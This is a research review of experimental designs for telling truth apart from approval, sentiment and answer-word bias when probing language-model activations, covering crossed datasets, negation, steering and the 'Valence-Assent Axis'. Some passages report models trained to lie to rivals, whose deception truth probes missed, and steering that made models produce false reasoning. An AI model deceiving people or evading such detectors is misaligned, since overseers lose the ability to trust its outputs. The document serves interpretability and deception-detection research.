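# Experimental designs that separate truth from approval and sentiment when probing language models

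## What a truth probe measures and how approval can pass for truth

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers build such probes because a model's output doesn't always reflect the information it holds. A model can write a falsehood while its internal state still distinguishes it from the truth, so a working probe would help detect deception. It would also let people find out what a model treats as true on questions whose answers they don't know.

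A probe picks up whatever separates the "true" examples from the "false" ones in its training data, and truth is rarely the only thing that does. The true statements may also be the ones most people accept, or the ones about things people approve of. A probe can then score well by detecting approval rather than truth. The problem is worse for moral statements, because the label "true" on "Stealing from a friend is wrong" usually comes from asking people what they think of stealing, so the label itself reflects approval.

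### Activations, probes and steering

A language model works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them, in part by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at one token after one layer is called an activation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the model predicts the next word from only the final vector at the last token, so the layers have to move everything relevant to that token. This is one reason researchers usually take the activation at the end of a statement.

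A linear probe receives only the activation, not the text. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far the activation lies along it. If the sum is above a threshold, the probe outputs "true".

The simplest way to find a direction requires no training. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) averaged a model's activations over true statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and subtracted the average over false ones to get the difference-in-means direction. They also used a variant that multiplies this direction by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the activations spread among statements with the same label. This turns the probe away from directions in which statements vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

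Accuracy and AUROC measure how well a probe performs. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the probe's threshold. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

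A probe's good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, label statements about the meaning of Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. When a statement was false, they steered the model with a direction computed from statements about cities. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, scored only 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

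That gap seems to be general. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between the covariance-adjusted one and the plain difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means than probing did. A probing result therefore can't substitute for a steering result, or vice versa.

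### Truth, sentiment, approval, endorsement and agreement

The statement "Stealing from a friend is wrong" has a negative sentiment because "stealing" and "wrong" are both unpleasant words. People disapprove of the act it concerns, but nearly everyone endorses the statement itself. If moral statements can be true, it is presumably true.

If one word is changed so that the statement reads "Stealing from a friend is fine," people still disapprove of the act, but now they reject the statement. Act approval is a judgment of what a statement describes, while endorsement is acceptance of the statement itself, always by somebody, such as the public, a user, or a character the model is playing. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true, unwelcome and gloomy in tone, and most people today endorse it. A tobacco company that denied it would change who endorses the statement but not whether it is true. *Truth-value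 judgment in language models* (2024) discusses a version of this problem, in which probes may pick out truth from a perspective other than the model's own.

The sentiment of a text can also differ from approval of the act it describes, since a cheerful narrator can describe a theft, but language models do not keep the two fully separate. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an experiment on seven models in which the narrator expressed an emotion unconnected with the act. Positive emotions raised the models' ratings of how acceptable the act was, negative emotions lowered them, and the effect reversed up to 20% of the yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models were less susceptible.

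A model's reply can agree with the user only if the user has taken a side. If a smoker writes that cigarettes are harmless and the model replies that this is right, the reply agrees with the user but is false. If a lung specialist writes that cigarettes are harmful and the model confirms it, the reply agrees with the user and is also true. An experimenter who looked only at conversations with lung specialists could not tell a signal for truth from a signal for agreement with the user.

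Truth, approval and sentiment tend to be correlated in ordinary text. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), models responded to false news headlines with markedly more fear and anger than to true ones. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, go further and argue that a single axis in the activations represents both "good" and "true". If they are right, a truth probe may pick up approval because of how models represent the two, as well as because the two are correlated in the data.

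### A confounded probe in numbers

A model with two numbers per activation is enough to show how approval can pass for truth. The activation for a statement is (t, 2s), where t is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and s is +1 if people approve of the act or thing it is about and −1 if they disapprove. The factor 2 makes approval the stronger signal. Each of t and s is +1 for half of the statements, and their correlation is 0.8, so they have the same sign for 90% of the statements.

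Among the true statements t is always 1 and s averages 0.8, so the mean activation is (1, 1.6). Among the false ones it is (−1, −1.6). The difference is (2, 3.2), which points the same way as (1, 1.6). A statement's score along this supposed truth direction is

t × 1 + 2s × 1.6 = t + 3.2s.

Approval raises or lowers the score by 3.2, and truth by only 1. Concordant items, on which truth and approval match, score +4.2 if true and approved and −4.2 if false and disapproved. On discordant items the two differ, so a true but disapproved item scores 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 and a false but approved one scores −1 + 3.2 = +2.2. With the threshold at zero, the probe correctly classifies the 90% of items that are concordant and misclassifies every discordant one.

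The problem is hard to see in the usual summary figures. On the training distribution, the probe has an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC is so high because the probe misranks a pair only when it combines a true but disapproved item with a false but approved one, and only 1% of pairs do. On a test set containing only these discordant items, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.

If approval has strength a instead of 2 and its correlation with truth is r, a true but disapproved item scores 1 − a²r. With a = 2, the score turns negative once r exceeds 0.25, when truth and approval match on only 63% of the items. If approval were no stronger than truth (a = 1), the score would stay positive for every correlation below 1. The size of the error therefore depends on how strongly the model represents the rival property, which can't be determined by inspecting the dataset.

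Steering does not reveal the error, because adding a multiple of (1, 1.6) to an activation raises truth and approval together. If the model's later layers used only the approval coordinate to choose between TRUE and FALSE, steering would still change the answer, and the experimenter would conclude that the model relies on a representation of truth.

Adjusting the probe direction for covariance helps in this example, but only when noise is low. Among the true statements, s varies but t does not, so the adjustment discounts approval and recovers the truth coordinate exactly. Real activations are noisier. If each coordinate also carries independent noise with variance v, the adjusted direction becomes proportional to (1, 1.6v / (1.44 + v)), and the average true but disapproved item is misclassified once v exceeds about 0.65. With Gaussian noise of that variance, the truth coordinate alone would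 still classify 89% of statements correctly.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a related result in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. It concerns classifiers that maximize the margin between classes, as logistic regression eventually does if it trains long enough on separable data. Even when the intended property separates the classes perfectly by itself, such a classifier puts some weight on a correlated property if that property matches the label on the items nearest the boundary. A few training items where the correlated property and the label don't match won't prevent this if those items are far from the boundary.

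An experiment on an image network tested how accurate a probe can be when it learns only features correlated with its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to detect a concept such as horses, collected the pictures without horses that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. Over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without any examples of their concept averaged 74%.

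### The four-cell crossed design

If the correlation in the example is 0, approval averages out within the true statements and within the false ones. The two means are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the direction between them measures only truth. This is why experiments use a crossed design, a dataset in which every combination of truth and approval occurs equally often.

| Cell | Example | Score if the probe's training data correlate at 0.8 | Score if they correlate at 0 |
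| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, approved | Florence Nightingale nursed soldiers in the Crimean War. | +4.2 | +1 |
| True, disapproved | Jack the Ripper murdered women in London. | −2.2 | +1 |
| False, approved | Florence Nightingale nursed soldiers in the Korean War. | +2.2 | −1 |
| False, disapproved | Jack the Ripper murdered women in Madrid. | −4.2 | −1 |

A researcher can train a new probe on such a set or use it to test an existing one. When testing an existing probe, it is important to report each cell separately. Across all four cells, the confounded probe has an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.75, which could easily be mistaken for a weak but real truth signal.

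Balancing the training data removes only the confusion between truth and approval that comes from the data. Suppose the model stores truth along a direction u and approval along a direction v, and the two are not at right angles. The difference in means on a balanced training set is still u, but a statement's score along u also includes a contribution from approval, in proportion to the overlap between u and v. This contribution appears in the table as a gap between approved and disapproved statements with the same truth value. If the probe's training data were balanced, such a gap is evidence about the model.

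*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found this kind of overlap in an experiment that crossed moral value with grammar. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about acts from very bad to very good and gave each one four versions with increasing numbers of errors, so that "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". People's moral and grammatical ratings of the 68 sentences correlated at 0.05, while those of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to the faultless sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". Inside the model, the sentences' positions along a moral direction and a grammatical one correlated at up to 0.75. Since the stimuli were balanced, the excess correlation has to come from the model.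 To check whether bad deeds and bad grammar were simply both improbable text, the researchers matched sentences for probability, and the model's ratings still correlated at 0.40.

Crossing controls only for the properties the researcher has crossed. In the table above, sentiment still varies with approval, since murder is both a disapproved act and an ugly word, and endorsement varies with truth, since the true statements are also the ones informed people accept. Each added yes-or-no property doubles the number of cells, so crossing truth, approval, sentiment and endorsement takes sixteen. There are always other properties a truth probe may track. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), for instance, lists coherence and likelihood.

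### What would count as belief-like encoding

Even a direction that doesn't track approval might be a by-product that plays no part in how the model works. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

A probe is accurate if the values it decodes are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is a weak test, as the worked example illustrates, because researchers have to measure it on settled, unambiguous statements. On those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Marks and Tegmark concede that their own statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein had shown that accuracy can be fragile, with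 probes that scored above 80% falling to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added.

A crossed dataset makes accuracy a much harder test, because a probe has to be right in the discordant cells too. But accuracy is still measured against labels that people supply, which may differ from what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may not represent the statement as either true or false. One remedy is to check the model's own answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the experimenters sampled five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discarded the questions on which its answer did not match the facts. Another approach is to implant false facts in a model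 through further training and then probe for them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the most plausible of these falsehoods scored like genuine knowledge on standard truth probes, as they should if the probes measure what the model has learned as true.

Coherence requires that the decoded values be consistent with one another. Rewording a statement should not change its value, negating it should reverse the value, and the same probe should work on both "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" and each of its halves. To test this, a crossed dataset needs reworded and negated versions of each item in addition to its four cells.

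Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on plants or sums. The evidence is mixed. In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark studied, probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. But a truth direction may not converge across layers equally well in every subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes from late layers pointed in similar directions for several factual tasks, but that this convergence was weaker for arithmetic. If approval correlates with truth in two subjects, an approval probe will transfer from one to the other and look uniform. It is therefore important to test uniformity on data where approval and truth are uncorrelated in both subjects, so that approval cannot explain the transfer.

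Use requires that the model draw on the representation when it produces its output, as one draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model asked to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Establishing use takes an intervention like this, so even a well-balanced dataset can't do it alone, but a crossed set can supply a cleaner direction to intervene with.

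Behaviour offers indirect evidence on coherence and use. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the beliefs a model states with the decisions it makes in a separate conversation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, including kidney disease screening. They inferred a single numerical degree of belief for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that such models act as if they had one belief per case, but it does not show where in the activations the belief lies or that any given probe measures it.

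### Why moral labels are harder

For facts, a researcher can fill all four cells, because evidence can establish where Jack the Ripper killed regardless of how anyone feels about it. Moral datasets have no such outside check. The ETHICS benchmark, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), keeps only scenarios on which its annotators largely agreed, so "wrong" means roughly "widely judged wrong". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the moral-judgment model Delphi, presents its training data as representative of people's morality without endorsing the particular judgments. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects that averaging individual judgments creates its own contradictions.

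Let s in the worked example now stand for endorsement by the annotators. Its correlation with the label is 1, so the discordant cells are empty and every activation is (1, 2) or (−1, −2). A probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe that uses only the second both classify every item perfectly, and they could not be distinguished by collecting more data of the same kind.

A researcher can have the model play a character whose moral views differ from the annotators'. A Roman slave-owner, for example, would reject "Slavery is wrong", so a model playing one can supply items on which the character's endorsement and the label disagree. But the label still depends on what present-day annotators accept. To separate moral truth from the annotators' acceptance, the researcher would need moral statements that are true but that the annotators reject, and some way of knowing that they are true.

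How much this confound matters depends on one's view of ethics. There is no confound if moral truth consists in what a community accepts, and there is no t to find if moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that models carry a distinct signal for factual-sounding statements with no truth value, such as claims about invented towns, and that probes with only two outputs force these into "true" or "false". A two-way probe would do the same to moral statements if they also had no truth value, and its accuracy would not reveal the error.

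Tone and approval of the act are easier to separate from truth, even for moral statements. "Stealing from a friend is wrong" and "Stealing from a friend is fine" are about the same disapproved act but have opposite truth labels, so a probe that detects only whether people approve of stealing cannot classify both correctly.

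## The finding that "good" and "true" share one axis

The strongest evidence that language models do not separate truth from approval comes from Lu and colleagues, who report a single axis for "good" and "true" that they call the Valence-Assent Axis. Valence is how good or bad something is, and assent is the model's acceptance of a factual claim.

### How the researchers found the axis

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model read 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", on 40 topics and answered A to support each statement or B to oppose it. In a second version, it rated each statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

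Lu and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and applied principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. The method uses no labels, so it doesn't force this component to match the model's opinions. They computed the component from 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

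At layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's verdict. No other component correlated with the verdict above 0.3. The researchers chose this layer because the components from the letter task and the rating task were most alike there, with a correlation of 0.761.

Supporting a statement means endorsing it, not approving of the act it mentions. A model that supports "Unpaid internships should be banned" presumably disapproves of unpaid internships. The value task alone therefore does not link the axis to goodness, and the argument depends on comparisons with other tasks.

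### How close the axes are

To find a valence axis, the researchers had the model classify 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as "Positive" or "Negative", and took the first principal component of those activations. For truth, they asked the model whether claims about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were "right" or "wrong". Positions along the value axis correlated at 0.964 with positions along the valence axis and at 0.995 with those along the truth axis. With a truth axis from sums such as "1+2=4", the correlation was 0.988.

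The axes themselves are much less alike. In the supplement, the vector for the value axis correlates at 0.556 with the valence vector and at 0.640 with the truth vector. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries would correlate at close to 0, so the axes do overlap, but 0.640 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees between value and truth.

Positions can agree almost perfectly along directions this far apart if most of the variation in a task lies along one line. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the value axis and the truth task's first principal component. Let k be the variance along that component divided by the variance along the part of the value axis at right angles to it. A principal component is uncorrelated with every direction at right angles to it, so the positions correlate at exactly

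1 / √(1 + (1 − c²) / (k c²)).

With a cosine of c = 0.64, a correlation of 0.995 implies that k is about 140. With the same k, a cosine of 0.3 would still give a correlation of 0.97. The high correlation therefore shows that the value axis separates claims the model calls right from those it calls wrong, but not that "good" and "true" have the same direction.

### Steering the answers and the reasoning

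Steering along the value axis changed the model's answers in other tasks. When the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, using the letters M and N, steering towards "support" made positive answers more likely. The regression coefficient, which would be 0 if steering had no effect, was 0.734 for this task and 0.839 when the model rated the headlines from 0 to 9. In another task, the model saw a row of Xs in place of a statement and then chose between two words. Steering shifted its choice in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" (0.795), but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple" (0.03).

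Steering also affected the model's answers to factual questions when it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers used 30 questions about the alphabetical order of words and 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. When they steered towards the false answer, the model gave it more often, and its reasoning often changed to fit that answer. They call reasoning that is factually wrong but consistent with the answer a "coherent hallucination". On a steering scale from −1 to 1, each one-unit increase towards the false answer multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 for word order and 19 for TruthfulQA.

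One question was whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Without steering, the open model Mistral 7B wrote that about 16% do, citing the State Department, and answered no. When steered slightly in the "support" direction, it attributed a figure of 65% to the same department and answered yes.

Qwen2.5-14B also wrote open-ended evaluations of contested or false statements, such as the claim that the number 8 brings wealth. Steering moved both its arguments and its conclusions from opposition to support. Graders classed 36.7% of its arguments as sound under the strongest steering towards support, compared with 66.7% under the strongest steering towards opposition.

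### Replication in eight models

Lu and colleagues repeated the main tests in eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In all eight, steering along the value axis shifted value and sentiment judgments and made coherent hallucinations on TruthfulQA more likely. The table gives their results for the alphabet task. The AUROC columns show how well positions along the axis predict the model's own answers and the correct answers.

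| Model | Correlation of positions, value and truth axes | Correlation of the axes themselves | AUROC, model's own answers | AUROC, correct answers | Model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
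| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In the smaller models, the axis follows the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones. The researchers conclude that it mainly reflects the model's internal confidence. A belief-like signal should follow the model's answers, since a model can have false beliefs, but so should a signal that only prepares the answer.

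The largest model is an exception. Its axis ranked true claims above false ones almost perfectly, although the model answered only 78% of the questions correctly. The axis predicted the model's actual answers less well than it separated true claims from false ones. If it contained only the coming answer, it should have predicted the answers better.

### Truth or a favourable answer

The main objection to the study is that the axis may represent whether the model is about to give a favourable answer, rather than goodness or truth. The activations come from the token just before the answer, where information about that answer is likely to be strong. In every task, one end of the axis corresponds to the favourable response ("support", "positive" or "right").

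*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the general problem with a game. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either the truth or the required answer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The alphabet task resembles the conversations with allies, because the correct answer to a true claim is always "right".

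Lu and colleagues include some relevant controls. The value and sentiment tasks use letters and digits as answers, so the value axis cannot simply come from words like "right". The letter prompts always mention the favourable option first, but the rating prompts mention the unfavourable end first, so option order alone can't explain the steering results. However, none of the prompts in the supplement swaps the codes so that A means "oppose", and none reverses the question. The valence and truth tasks, which produced the correlations of 0.964 and 0.995, both use answer words that are positive or negative. A quarter of the valenced word pairs also concern truth or knowledge, such as "true" and "false", so the stimuli also mix the two properties.

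The experiment with the row of Xs strengthens the objection, because steering still favoured "correct" over "incorrect" when there was no claim to evaluate. Steering on a "right or wrong?" question could therefore work partly by making the word "right" more likely. Some of the transcripts fit this explanation. Under slight steering towards opposition, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that 43% of American adults had passports and that this was more than 20%, and then answered no.

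*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers related evidence from model weights. It lists one neuron that promotes "true" and "yes" while suppressing "false", and another that promotes "no" and "nope" while suppressing "yes" and "true". At least some model components therefore promote or suppress affirmative answers and words for truth together.

But an effect on the final word cannot explain why Mistral's passport figure changed before the model gave its answer, or the results of the open-ended evaluations, which had no prescribed answer words. A broader tendency to affirm whatever the prompt proposes would explain both, even if the axis does not represent truth. A signal of progress might also look similar. In Qwen3-8B, *The Value Axis* (2026) identified a direction that separates text before the model satisfies a criterion from text after, and that promotes words of encouragement such as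 the Chinese for "go further".

Even if the axis represents truth when a model answers a question, it may not when the model reads a statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions from the two sets of probes were almost at right angles in Llama-3.1-8B.

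Some evidence also suggests that models don't represent every kind of "good" on one axis. Cho and colleagues removed a direction associated with morality from the activations, which repaired the grammar judgments that moral value had distorted. If the model had judged morality and grammar along a single axis, removing that axis should have damaged the grammar judgments.

### A test with reversed questions

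Reversing the question would help distinguish these explanations. "Is it true that 'a' comes before 'b'?" and "Is it false that 'a' comes before 'b'?" are about the same claim, but the correct answer to the first is yes and to the second is no. The two questions should have the same position on an axis that tracks whether the claim is true, but fall on opposite sides of an axis that tracks whether the model is about to answer "yes".

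To separate the answer word from the verdict (whether the model affirms or rejects what the question asks), the experimenter has to both reverse the question and swap the code, so that "No" expresses an affirmative verdict. The table shows the position each explanation predicts for the true claim that "a" comes before "b".

| Question | Code | Correct answer | Axis tracks truth of the claim | Axis tracks the verdict | Axis tracks the answer word |
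| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it true? | Ordinary | Yes | + | + | + |
| Is it true? | Swapped | No | + | + | − |
| Is it false? | Ordinary | No | + | − | − |
| Is it false? | Swapped | Yes | + | − | + |

For a false claim, every sign reverses. The axis may also mix all three signals, and the design can measure each one. Let S₁ to S₄ be half the difference between the average positions of true and false claims in the four rows. If the contributions add up, they are

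truth = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄) / 4,

verdict = (S₁ + S₂ − S₃ − S₄) / 4,

answer word = (S₁ − S₂ − S₃ + S₄) / 4.

This design does not separate truth from approval, because that also requires claims from a crossed dataset. An axis that tracks approval of acts would place every claim about Jack the Ripper's murders low, regardless of the question, the code or the city.

Experiments on models' answers show that a model can be biased towards an answer word with almost no bias towards a verdict, or the reverse. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied the question, the labels and the printed order of the options across 20 moral dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no", but almost no preference between affirmative and negative verdicts. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards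 either word, but a bias of +0.42 towards affirmative verdicts.

The experimenter also has to check that the model's answer reverses when the question does. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), some models answered yes to 19–36% of questions when asked whether an action was "wise", and to 75–90% when asked whether it was "unwise" or a mistake. Other models mostly answered no to both. An experimenter who assumed that those models' answers had reversed would misclassify many items.

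The wording matters too, because "yes" to "Is this not good?" can mean either that it is good or that it is not. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that for such negated adjectives, models mostly used "yes" to affirm the adjective in English (average share 0.97) but rarely did so in Chinese (0.21). Asking "Is it false that…?" should be less ambiguous.

Nobody appears to have run this test on the Valence-Assent Axis, but Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, ran much of it on other judgments, using models that included Qwen2.5-14B. They trained a probe on final-layer activations to detect whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. With the prompt "Is the proposed answer correct?", the probe had an AUROC of 0.815. When they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe scored 0.650. When they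 kept the original question but made "No" mean correct, it scored 0.640.

A probe that tracked only correctness would have stayed at 0.815 in both conditions, and one that tracked only the answer word would have fallen to about 0.185. The result suggests that the probe tracked a mixture, in which the answer word probably counted for more than the verdict, since the two changes caused similar drops. The word's positive or negative meaning also seems to matter, because the probe still scored 0.787 when the code used digits and 0 meant correct. These averages may understate the effect of the answer, since the probe's score fell in the cases where the model applied the reversed instruction. Reversing the question reduced the probe to chance on two other judgments: whether one statement follows from another (0.504) and whether a response is safe (0.480).

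Jang and colleagues could still recover the judgment. They compared activations for the same input under different instructions, found the few directions along which these differed most consistently, and removed those directions from the probe. The probe's AUROC on the reversed questions then rose to 0.802 for correctness, 0.827 for logical consequence and 0.891 for safety. The models therefore carried a signal for the judgment that could be separated from how they had to express it.

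The interference appeared mainly in late layers, after the judgment had become readable. Lu and colleagues took their axis from layer 28 of 48, so it may pick up less of the coming answer than a final-layer probe would. But they chose the axis because activations varied most along it, not because it predicted correctness, so a strong answer signal could still dominate it. Jang and colleagues also did not test whether the signals for correctness and safety share a direction once the influence of the answer is removed.

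## Negated statements and crossed moral predicates

Negating a statement changes the claim itself, whereas reversing a question changes only the answer a model has to give. Negation usually takes only one word. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, although they share a topic and almost all of their words. A probe that detects something about the topic, such as whether people like Paris, will give both much the same score. A probe that detects approval will also score "Jack the Ripper did not murder women in London" much like the true statement without "not", because both are about the same disapproved act.

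Negation is the easiest way to decorrelate truth from other properties, since a researcher can apply it to an existing dataset without finding new facts. It only works if each fact appears in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true ("The city of Paris is not in Italy"), and negated and false. If all the affirmative statements were true and all the negated ones false, the word "not" would be enough to predict the label.

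Negation also weakens the link between truth and likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a text. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with LLaMA-2-70B's log probability at 0.85 for statements about cities, but at −0.63 for their negations. For translations of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Standardising log probability within each set and then pooling the affirmative and negated statements reduces the correlations to about 0.11 for cities and 0.03 for translations.

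### Why probes fail on "not"

Early language models were very poor at negation. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested two sizes of Google's BERT model on sentence beginnings such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Both models gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one for 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark observed a geometric reason in LLaMA-2-13B for the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found in truth probes. In early layers, the axis from false to true for statements about cities pointed the opposite way from the axis for their negations. In later layers the two axes were roughly at right angles, and later still they pointed the same way.

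Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failures with two directions. The general truth direction, G, points from false to true whether or not a statement contains "not". The polarity-sensitive direction, P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. A statement's activation is then approximately

m + tG + tpP,

where m is the mean activation for statements of that polarity on that topic, t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

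For affirmative statements this becomes m + t(G + P), so a probe trained only on them learns the direction G + P. For negated statements it becomes m + t(G − P). The score that the probe gives a negated statement, measured from the topic mean, is the dot product

t(G − P) · (G + P) = t(|G|² − |P|²),

where |G| and |P| are the lengths of the two directions. If P is longer than G, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If they are equally long, it performs at chance, and if G is longer it works, though with a smaller margin than on affirmative statements. This matches what happened to the axes in LLaMA-2-13B as they went from opposed to perpendicular to aligned.

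The table shows the first of these cases in a model with two numbers per activation, where G is (1, 0) and P is (0, 2).

| Statement | t | p | tp | Activation minus m | Score along G + P | Score along G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
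| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

The product tp is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the word "not". P could therefore represent something simpler than truth, such as whether Paris and France are associated. Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a signal, which they called "close association". This signal matches truth exactly on affirmative statements.

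The remedy is to train on both polarities, so that tp averages out and the difference in means points along G. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with four forms of each fact. The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Adding the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements gave a general direction with an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between the two added directions was −0.415. If they were equally long, P was about 1.6 times as long as G, so the formula predicts the near-total inversion on negated facts.

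Training on negations also changes how well a direction steers the model. On Marks and Tegmark's steering scale, where 1 is a full effect, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the score of the difference-in-means direction in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85 and that of the logistic regression direction from 0.13 to 0.33. But adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to statements of the form "x is larger than y" lowered the difference-in-means score from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the resulting probes were more accurate.

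Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from the two directions. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements. On 52 scenarios in which the model itself produced a lie after preliminary context, the classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

In a comment on that summary, Kretschmar asked whether G is a feature the model uses or only a combination of others. G might, for example, point from false to true in English but from true to false in French. According to the reply, the experiments could not rule this out, but the direction worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and different punctuation. The same objection applies to approval. Balancing affirmative and negated statements cancels a signal that reverses with "not", but a signal that reverses between approved and disapproved acts would survive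 if the training data contained only neutral facts about cities. To detect that signal, a researcher has to vary approval too.

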